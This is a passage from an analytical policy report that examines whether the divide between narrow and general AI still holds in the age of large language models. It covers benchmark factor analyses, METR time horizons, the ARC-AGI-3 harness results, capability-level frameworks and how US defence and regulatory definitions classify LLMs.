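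Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. At that correlation, scores on one task account for about 31 percent (0.56 squared) of the variation in scores on the other. Three partly independent factors, which the team interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the models' scores. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text.

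Burnell and colleagues warned that their sample of 29 models was small and that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly. Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Kearns describes an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a single factor explained 66 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75 percent for 156 models on ten tests.

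Correlations like these can have a simpler cause than a general ability, even though they look like strong evidence for one. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, vocabulary and running speed would rise together because older children do better at both. Language models also improved over the period of these studies. Kearns argued that the main factor is largely a proxy for model size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined release dates instead, using a July 2026 leaderboard and the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve tests. Date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor, but removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variation only from 74.5 percent to about 60 percent.

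Zhu also checked whether a single overall score was enough to predict how a model would do on tests of professional work and software tool use. Three factor scores predicted slightly better than one with the best-fitting statistical methods, but worse with another type of method. The overall score is useful, but a buyer who relies on it alone may lose some information about what a model is good at.

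The newest models may also be less uniform than earlier ones. Krakauer found that one component explained 92 percent of the variation on four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent after September 2024, when developers began to release models that work through long chains of reasoning. The second figure is based on four models, and Krakauer treats the change as provisional.

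The shared variation matters less for footnote 12 than the fact that one model could take all the tests, and it matters even less for general AI. Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it does not show how any of them compares with a person. A task that every model fails contributes nothing to the analysis, even if it is important to human work.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the measure that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict, does compare models with people, at least for some kinds of work. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The organisation fits a curve for a system's chance of success as tasks take skilled people longer. The 50 percent horizon is the length of task at which the curve falls to 50 percent. One can write such a curve as

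P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that h is ten hours and k is 1. The chance of success reaches 80 percent only for tasks of two and a half hours or less. For 99 percent, the limit is about six minutes.

The gap matters to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its work. A programmer may be happy with a tool that succeeds half the time if its failures are obvious and do little harm. An officer using it to plan a fuel delivery would want something closer to the six-minute figure. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. But it has found very similar growth in the 50 and 80 percent horizons, and says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects the same at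 higher levels. If so, models will become reliable at tasks of a given length some time after they begin to succeed at them occasionally.

In 2025 the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its existing tasks were becoming too limited to measure the models, and it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

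A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found that horizons grew similarly but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage a day's programming but only about a minute of some other job.

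Even within software, success is uneven. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that models did worse when people judged the work as a whole.

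### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test set-up

The ARC-AGI-3 test more directly addresses whether a model can learn something new, a question that Brown and colleagues left open. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch and reports that people can solve all of them.

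AI systems did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two leading models of early 2026. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on how ARC Prize connected it to the games.

The connecting software is called a harness. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers had it do. With the second harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent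 at every setting.

The choice of harness caused some confusion in the press. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI also says that Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so its very low standard score was partly due to how ARC Prize ran it.

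Neither harness contains a method for any particular game, so both results count against footnote 12. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The second is a better guide to what a customer could do with Astra, and it is closer to how people play, since they remember what they were thinking one move earlier. With that harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

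ARC Prize still wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and a model that masters them has learned one kind of skill quickly. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

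Astra was also strong in mathematics. Its developer, OpenAI, reports that it scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of research mathematics problems. At scores this high, the test can no longer show much difference between Astra and a better model.

### Footnote 12 after GPT-3

The council used an "apparent" need for separate methods to explain why general AI was so far away. By May 2020 that explanation had failed for tasks that people can put into words, because GPT-3 answered questions, translated and did simple arithmetic without a separate method for any of them. The footnote described the practice of 2016, and later results do not make that description false.

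The image classifiers and AlphaGo stayed as narrow as before, and OpenAI got its breadth by training something else. A defender of the footnote could therefore argue that nobody had extended a narrow solution. But the Transformer began as a tool for translation, and predicting the next word is itself a single task with a single objective. Researchers enlarged this solution to a narrow problem, trained it on much more varied data, and found that it could do many other things, which is very close to what the council had called infeasible.

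Evidence against the old view was therefore available to anyone who repeated it after May 2020. The Congressional Research Service could have taken that evidence into account in its update that November. GPT-3 also came close to two of the council's milestones, transfer learning and a single method for many applications, but not to the housecleaning robot.

The experiments rule out one explanation for the gap between narrow and general AI, but they do not establish how far away general AI is, because other obstacles may remain. One could be reliability. Another could be work whose quality no program can check, such as judging whether a campaign plan is sound. However, low scores have been a poor guide to such obstacles. The best ARC-AGI-3 result on the standard harness rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent within 2026.

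Whether a system counts as general AI also depends on the definition. In 2020, GPT-3 arguably met the loose definition in the CNAS primer. The White House report required the full range of cognitive tasks, and Astra's results in games and mathematics cover only a small part of that range.

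## Arguments for and against dividing AI into narrow and general

The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 definitions of narrow and general AI don't cover a model that can do many tasks but does some of them worse than a person. Such a model is neither narrow, because it isn't limited to specific application areas, nor general, because it doesn't match people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

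Because of this gap, "all current AI systems are narrow" can mean two things. If "narrow" means "built for a specific application area", the statement was close to true in 2016, and GPT-3 made it false in 2020. If "narrow" means "not general", the statement was still true after GPT-3, but it meant only that no machine matched people at everything. A machine that could do nine-tenths of a general staff's work as well as its officers do would still be narrow in this sense.

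Readers can easily confuse the two meanings. Suppose a procurement officer reads that LLMs are narrow because they fall short of people at some tasks. He may conclude that an LLM has one purpose, that testers can check it against that purpose, and that nobody will use it for anything else. None of this follows from a system not being general. It is roughly true of an image classifier because its developers built it for one job.

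### Five systems compared

Breadth, skill, autonomy and capacity for harm are separate properties, but the words "narrow" and "general" don't distinguish between them. The table gives rough judgements for five systems. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, with separate training for each game.

| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy | Capacity for harm |
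|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone image classifier | One task | Good on familiar kinds of picture, unreliable on others | None; an analyst decides what to do | Low beside an analyst, high in a weapon that fires on its labels |
| AlphaZero | Three board games | Better than any person | Chooses its own moves within a game | Almost none |
| GPT-3 | Many tasks with text | Uneven, often below a skilled person | Answers when someone types a prompt | Moderate, for example through misleading text in bulk |
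| A frontier agent of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra with software tools | Many tasks with text, code, mathematics and unfamiliar games | Above nearly everyone at some tasks, unreliable at others | Works through long tasks within limits that its operator sets | High if it can reach important computer networks |
| Hypothetical AGI | The full range of cognitive tasks | At least human | As much as its operators allow, or more if they lose control | At least that of a capable person, multiplied by the number of copies |

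AlphaZero has the highest skill in the table and the least capacity for harm. The classifier is less skilled, but it could kill people if an engineer connected it to a gun. That connection would change its autonomy and capacity for harm without altering the program, so an official who knows only that a system is narrow knows very little about how dangerous it is.

### What the boundary is good for

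The boundary has real advantages for people who buy and test equipment. A narrow system has a known job, so testers can collect examples of that job and count the failures. If a classifier finds every truck in n test pictures, its true miss rate p is probably small, and one can say how small by solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 pictures without a miss, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the classifier misses fewer than one truck in a thousand. This only holds if the test pictures resemble the ones that the drones will take. For a general-purpose model, nobody can draw up a matching set of tests, because nobody knows everything that its users will ask of it.

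A focus on narrow AI also directed attention to serious faults in systems that armed forces were already using. The National Science and Technology Council noted that people could construct images that look like random noise to a human but that a trained model confidently labels as a particular object. The council also considered it a major challenge to build systems that can move safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where unpredictable things happen. Officials' work on these problems in 2017 was worthwhile regardless of when general AI might arrive.

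The distinction also protects people from hype. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that the public could not sensibly debate the dangers of superintelligence without knowing that a narrow system's skill at one task does not carry over to others. People naturally assume that a machine that plays world-class Go could at least cope with driving a car, because every intelligent thing they had met before AI was an animal or a person, with some general intelligence.

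That was good advice about the systems of 2016. Readers who apply it to an LLM may make the opposite mistake and assume that one that writes good computer code must be useless at chemistry.

### Felten's case for levelling off

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the White House report. In early 2018 he wrote a series of posts arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considered tasks such as face recognition, where a program's performance is its error rate. He assumed that the program's error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays the same, and that a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. If people use whichever of the two is better, the value of each decision is

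V(t) = R − (R − W) × min(h, e(t))

where h is the human error rate and e(t) is the program's error rate at time t. AI adds nothing until it catches up with people, then adds a lot quickly, and then almost nothing, because few errors remain.

The image-recognition results in the White House report can illustrate the model. Between 2011 and 2015, the best program's error rate halved about every 1.4 years, and it fell below the human rate of 5 percent in roughly 2014. After that, perfect labelling could eliminate at most five errors per hundred pictures, and at the same pace, half of those would be gone within about 1.4 years.

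Felten admitted that the model was too simple, since a better solution to one task may make other tasks possible. Its larger limitation is that it applies to tasks with a maximum score, such as labeling a picture of a truck, but not to planning a war or designing a weapon, which have no maximum score.

Chess, another of Felten's examples, supports the argument less well than it seems to. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduced his point that the ratings of chess computers had risen in almost a straight line for over 30 years, although computing power had grown exponentially. On this rating scale, a player who is 100 points stronger should win 64 percent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 gives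 a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating therefore produces an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and beating opponents is mostly what armed forces care about.

Felten ended the post by promising to consider the Singularity, his term for the intelligence explosion, "in a world where task-specific AI is all we have". That was a fair description of early 2018, but at least part of the sceptical case he was building therefore depended on the boundary between narrow and general AI, and needed to be reconsidered after GPT-3.

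### Whether the right policies are the same either way

The council's argument for giving superintelligence little weight does not depend on anything like Felten's model. It wrote that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term if the fears are justified are "almost exactly the same" as those it should adopt if they are not. This is a claim about the best action under two hypotheses. Let p be the probability that the fears are justified. The expected value of a policy a is then

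p × U(a, justified) + (1 − p) × U(a, unjustified)

where U is the value of the policy under each hypothesis. If the same policy gives the highest value in both cases, it also gives the highest expected value for every p between 0 and 1. The government can then choose it without forecasting anything. If the premise is true, the argument is a good one, and the expert surveys hardly matter.

The premise fails for any policy that helps under only one hypothesis, because the decision to adopt it depends on the forecast. Suppose a precaution costs c in either case and prevents a loss L only if the fears are justified, which has probability p. The precaution is worth adopting if p × L is greater than c. If it costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, p must be above 2 percent, so the government should adopt it at 5 percent but not at 1 percent.

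The council's premise holds for some policies and fails for others.

| Policy | If fears of superintelligence are unjustified | If they are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Software assurance and testing | Check that systems do their job before relying on them | The same, with more effort |
| Technical skills in government | Hire and train people who understand AI | The same |
| Protecting model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model | Leave most of it to companies, which lose sales if a rival copies the file | Protect the file from foreign intelligence services, at much greater cost |
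| Tracking compute, the computing power that training uses | Little need; a register would burden data centres | Watch for very large training runs |
| Evaluation before deployment | Test the model for its intended use | Also test for dangerous abilities that no customer asked for, and perhaps before the developer's own staff use it |

Most of the council's 23 recommendations resemble the top two rows. They include evidence-based checks on AI that helps make important decisions about individuals, a mature field of AI safety engineering, and technical experts in senior positions at regulatory agencies. None of the 23 mentions general AI or superintelligence. The recommendation that AI systems should be "secure and resilient to intelligent adversaries" comes closest to protecting model weights. Other recommendations cover monitoring milestones, which would have given some warning if the hypothesis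 that looked less likely proved right.

A defender of the council could reply that the three lower policies are useful without superintelligence, because criminals could misuse a stolen or untested LLM. This is true, and it considerably narrows the difference between what the two hypotheses call for. But the policies are then useful because a single model has become broad and skilled enough to be worth stealing, which an official who classes LLMs as "narrow AI" is likely to overlook. The two hypotheses also still call for different amounts of protection, since security that keeps out criminals may not keep out a foreign state.

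The council also limited its claim to the near to medium term. In 2016, hardly any model was worth stealing through espionage, and a register of large training runs would have had few entries. The claim was therefore much closer to the truth then than it is now. The council didn't specify a date or event that should prompt officials to review the claim, although it could have used its milestones for this.

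The council went further and said that the "best way to build capacity" for speculative long-term risks was to tackle the less extreme risks of the day, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. This makes a lot of sense, because a testing laboratory that already exists can take on harder tests. But practice on small risks helps with large ones only if they are similar enough, and inspecting self-driving cars teaches people little about guarding a file from spies.

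In his review, Bundy praised the report because it "wisely ignores" concerns about the Singularity. He summarised its argument as being that the immediate actions "should be the same" in either case. This summary, published a month after the report, omitted the report's word "almost", which was the only sign that some policies might differ. The council had also asked for some attention to harmful superintelligence, so it did not ignore the subject.

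Edward Rubin's law article *Beneficial Precaution* starts from the same two hypotheses and reaches a different conclusion. If the sceptics about the Singularity are right, society doesn't need to do anything. If they are wrong and society has not prepared, Rubin expected extreme inequality and mass unemployment that would probably destroy democracy. He compared this with climate change, about which specialists disagreed for some three decades, and wanted policymakers to "develop and energetically implement" strategies despite the disagreement. Rubin may have overstated the dangers, and climate specialists could at least measure what they disagreed about. But he weighed the wasted effort of unnecessary preparation against the harm of being unprepared, a comparison that the council's argument leaves out.

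### Breadth and danger

One objection to the boundary is that a system's breadth is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several strategically important kinds of AI and says that some could "arrive before or after AGI". One could design and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Another could plan and carry out complex cyber attacks on power grids or defence networks. A third could do all the work of AI research without people, which might lead to superintelligence. Each of these requires only a few abilities, if the system is good enough at them, and the same system could be very bad at storytelling or music.

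The order in which a system gains its abilities also matters. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) makes this point with the example of a model that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

A defender of the division can answer that nobody said narrow AI was safe. JASON worried about unreliable neural networks in lethal weapons, and Allen and Chan listed swarms of explosive drones. This defends the scope claim well, since a strategy for narrow AI can deal with very dangerous machines, but it doesn't support the priority claim. Officials who think extreme danger begins with general AI will wait because general AI is far off, and an AI that can design pathogens could arrive in the meantime.

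Breadth adds some dangers of its own. A thief who copies a general-purpose model gets all of its abilities, rather than the single one a classifier would provide. If a hospital, a bank and a command post all use the same model, the same fault can appear in all three on the same day. However, breadth alone does not transform a society. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that a general-purpose technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

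### General capability from narrow services

Eric Drexler also challenged the division between narrow and general AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that general capability need not come from a single general machine. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit.

AI research itself consists of narrow tasks: collecting data, choosing a network design, training the network and testing the result. If there is a service for each task, the services together can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one. A defence ministry with separate programs for translation, imagery and logistics might one day need to identify ships by the sound of their engines. The development services would build a program for that. Every component would be narrow, but the ministry could get any task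 done, and in time at a level far beyond human ability.

It is unclear whether this would count as general AI under the council's definition, which refers to "a notional future AI system", because a reader could see the collection as one system or as thousands. An official who inspected the programs one at a time would find only narrow AI and report that nothing had changed. Felten's world, in which all AI is task-specific, could therefore still contain very broad superhuman capability.

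Drexler's argument also partly supports the boundary. He thought that services with limited tasks would be easier to control than a single agent with its own long-term goals, so a government might choose to keep its AI narrow. But the AI might not stay narrow, because passing work between hundreds of services is slow and loses information, and a competitor with one broad system might be faster.

LLMs have since weakened his forecast somewhat, because developers achieved broad capabilities more cheaply by training one model on a wide range of data. Agents that call on search engines, calculators and other models look a little like the services he described. His logical point, that narrow systems can combine into a general one, holds either way.

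### Near-term and long-term

The boundary between narrow and general AI often also served as a boundary between near-term and long-term problems. The council called its concerns about superintelligence both "long-term" and "speculative", as if the two went together. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge objected to this kind of division in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), arguing that the two sets of problems are connected. Present problems can grow into larger ones, they argued, and the research methods, rules and institutions that people create now will shape what is possible later. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also co-written the review of 95 AI forecasts that the council cited.

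Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone asked what "near-term" and "long-term" even mean. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they separated four questions that people tend to run together:

- whether the work concerns existing AI or much more advanced AI
- whether the effects come soon or last far into the future
- how certain or speculative the effects are
- how extreme the effects are

Automated cyber attacks show why it helps to consider separately how soon a risk could arise, how severe it would be, how likely it is, and how long its effects would last. Attackers can use existing models, so the risk is near-term. But a successful attack on a power grid would also be extreme, its likelihood is hard to estimate, and a war that started with it could affect people for generations. An official who sorts risks only into near-term and long-term wouldn't know where to put such an attack, and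 might leave it out of both categories.

These criticisms have a practical reply. Budgets cover a year or a few years, staff have limited time, and a minister has to know whose job a problem is, so ministries have to divide the work somehow. People who study distant systems may also waste years on designs that nobody builds. But a ministry can divide its work by type of threat or by the skills required, without assuming that everything extreme is also far in the future.

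### Levels in place of a line

Several researchers have tried to replace the line between narrow and general AI with a scale. Morris and colleagues published the best-known attempt. One of them, Shane Legg, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. They examined nine existing definitions of AGI and decided that a definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. They kept the division between narrow and general but added levels of performance to both.

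| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
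| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None; this would be superintelligence |

Above the Emerging level, the scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares it with people who are literate and fluent in English. The scale solves much of the original problem because it gives early LLMs a name, "emerging AGI", meaning that they are broad but not very good. An official can say that a model has moved up a level without claiming that AGI has arrived.

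A system's level depends on how it performs at "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues declined to fix the share. They thought it would be very high but below 100 percent. The choice of share can change a system's level. For example, a model that reaches the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten, the 60th on three and the 20th on one is Expert if the required share is more than half, Competent if it is nine-tenths, and at best Emerging if it is 100 percent. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory.

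Morris and colleagues treated autonomy separately from ability. Their six levels of autonomy are no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert, and an independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose among them, so a ministry could use a very capable model only as a consultant that answers when an officer asks. In 2023, they expected full autonomy to become practical with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Partial autonomy arrived sooner than that might suggest, since by 2026 METR was testing agents on software tasks that take people many hours.

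The levels also describe danger more precisely than a division that treats narrow AI as a present concern and general AI as a future one. Morris and colleagues thought that below the Expert level, most of the risk comes from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. They associated Expert AGI with mass job loss and the top two levels with most of the existential risks. They also warned that AI could destabilize relations between states if it moves up the levels faster than diplomats and regulators can respond. These are informed guesses, and a narrow system that designs pathogens would not fit them well.

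### Critics of the levels

The framework grades performance in fine steps but divides breadth only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this division and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks that an agent masters. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains.

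The table of levels still leaves a gap between narrow and general AI. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one has a wide range that includes learning new skills. A model that has a wide range of skills but cannot learn new ones fits neither column. Whether ChatGPT was such a model depends on whether picking up a task from examples in a prompt counts as learning, since the model keeps nothing after the conversation ends.

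*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a problem of authority in defining AGI by levels. Several levels make it harder to change the criteria after the fact than a single threshold does, but no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests. The choice of tests, certification and any revision also remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, which builds some of the models itself. This matters little for a research paper, but if a treaty or procurement rule referred to "Expert AGI", states would want someone more neutral to decide what it means.

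### A score for general intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the list of tasks that the levels lacked. By their definition, an AGI must be at least as versatile and as skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on human ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten of these abilities, made each worth up to 10 points, and counted an AI as AGI if it scored all 100. They described tasks for each ability, from predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to recalling the plot of a film.

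| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have since overtaken both, but the profile is still instructive. GPT-5 gained most of its points in mathematics, reasoning and the senses, and none in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this lack of memory to amnesia, because the model has to relearn its surroundings in every interaction.

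They also warned about "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover a weakness. A company may paste its entire codebase into a model's input because the model can't remember it, or attach a search engine because the model recalls facts unreliably. They thought such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A military planner might be less concerned. If an agent can run a supply depot by keeping written notes, it doesn't matter much that the notes are a substitute for memory, provided they still work after several weeks.

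The total depends heavily on which scores are counted and how they are combined. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed, for a user who only needs text, raises GPT-5 to 44 points out of 70, or 63 percent. Multiplying all ten scores and taking the tenth root gives zero, because one score is zero. This method is closer to the paper's comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. The paper acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, and it recommends publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

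They also acknowledged that their sample tasks are in English and reflect particular cultures, that the knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and that the score leaves out physical skill. Graders use their own judgement, so two of them may give the same model different totals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that existing measures do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes another taxonomy of abilities.

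The score also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's results on research problems could not raise the score. This limit makes sense for a measure of generality but is a serious limitation for security, because a model's most dangerous abilities may be those that far exceed that level.

### Whether to keep the word

Some critics would rather abandon AGI as a research goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions of the term, including one that places AGI at the point where AI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which is nearly superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,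 Where's the Finish Line?* He added that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived.

If he is right, a policy that begins when general AI arrives may never have a clear starting date. A government could instead tie its precautions to particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and test each new model for them. Morris and colleagues leaned towards including dangerous abilities in any test for AGI, but noted that malicious developers could train their models on a public test of this kind until the models passed it.

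## How laws and defence rules classified large language models

Researchers can leave a definition imprecise, but an official applying a rule has to decide whether a particular product falls under it. A rule could fit an LLM badly because its definition of AI might leave LLMs out, or because its duties might depend on something an LLM lacks, such as a single task or an intended use. In either case, lawmakers would have to add provisions later.

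An LLM is a neural network, like many earlier systems, but it has no particular task. LLMs should therefore fit easily into rules based on technique (how a system works) or function (what it does in operation), while rules based on task or purpose should have needed new categories. Several American rules and one European law allow a rough test of these expectations.

### The five limbs of section 238(g)

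In August 2018, Congress defined AI in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The definition has five parts, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, objected to every part in *AI Principles*, its October 2019 recommendations on military ethics. The table pairs the board's objections with a rough judgement of whether an LLM qualifies.

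| Limb | What counts as AI | Does an LLM qualify? | The board's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system that works in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that learns from data | Probably, because it learns from data | Confuses AI with autonomy |
| 2 | A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, communication or action | Yes | Overlooks abilities that people lack, such as sonar |
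| 3 | A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks | Yes | Treats human thinking as the model for machines |
| 4 | A set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task | Yes | May leave out simple physical work |
| 5 | A system designed to act rationally, including software agents that pursue goals | An agent does; a plain chatbot may not | Depends on a disputed idea of rationality |

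Congress passed the act almost two years before GPT-3 appeared. The definition still covers LLMs because no part of it limits how many tasks a system can do.

The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that two earlier companion bills, H.R. 4625 and S. 2217 of December 2017, would have given the government a definition of AI. The bills also defined narrow AI and artificial general intelligence separately, in terms close to those of the 2016 White House report. Congress left both terms out of section 238(g), so nobody has to decide whether an LLM is narrow or general AI before applying the section.

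The board's most relevant criticism for LLMs is that limb 1 is unclear about whether it covers systems that learn during development and then stay "frozen". LLMs usually work this way, but they qualify under other limbs either way.

In his 2026 analysis, *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Dalton considered the definition's breadth useful for an organisation that plans decades ahead, because new methods will probably meet at least one of its criteria. But he warned that it could also cover ordinary automation, and that vendors could exploit this to sell conventional software as AI. He noted that the definition has no test for computing power, large-scale data or unexpected new abilities. It therefore cannot distinguish an LLM from a small image classifier, and any rule that treats them differently needs a further category.

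The definition also spread beyond its original purpose. In January 2019, the Congressional Research Service described it as a definition only for section 238 of a defence law. Congress then adopted it by cross-reference in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which governs how federal agencies use AI, so it came to apply to chatbots in civilian offices.

### Regulating "narrow" AI outside government

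Memorandum M-21-06 used the boundary between narrow and general AI more explicitly than any other rule considered here. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and regulation, issued it to advise agencies on how to regulate AI in the private sector. OMB published its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) in the Federal Register on 13 January.

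In the draft, Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, adopted the broad definition from section 238(g) but wrote that the memorandum "focuses on" narrow AI, which performs "domain-specific or specialized tasks". Russell Vought, then OMB's acting director, also put "more theoretical applications" of strong or general AI outside its scope. He described these as AI that meets any of three conditions:

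- it may be sentient or conscious
- it can do a wide variety of activities across domains, at least as well as a person
- it can improve its own general cognitive abilities to human level or beyond

The first condition resembles Searle's question about minds, and the second is about ability. An official could therefore have argued that a system was outside the scope because it might be conscious, even if it did little that mattered to a regulator.

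The draft memorandum described the kind of AI it focused on and the kind it excluded. GPT-3 would have fit neither description, just as it fit neither of the White House definitions of 2016.

Because it was based on ability, the exclusion would also have had the perverse effect of removing systems from the draft's guidance as they became more capable. If a company's model advised bank customers, drafted contracts and read medical scans, and it improved from below human level to above it, regulators would have had guidance on the weaker version but not on the stronger one.

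The final memorandum came out on 17 November 2020, nearly six months after GPT-3. Vought kept the sentence about narrow AI unchanged and deleted the exclusion. He gave no reason in the passage on scope. GPT-3 may have had nothing to do with the deletion, since the public comment period had closed in March, before GPT-3 appeared.

The change matters legally because, under the final text, an LLM counts as AI by the statutory definition and nothing excludes it. But the memorandum focuses on specialised systems. A lawyer at a regulatory agency could reasonably apply it to an LLM, while a colleague could just as reasonably object that it was written without LLMs in mind.

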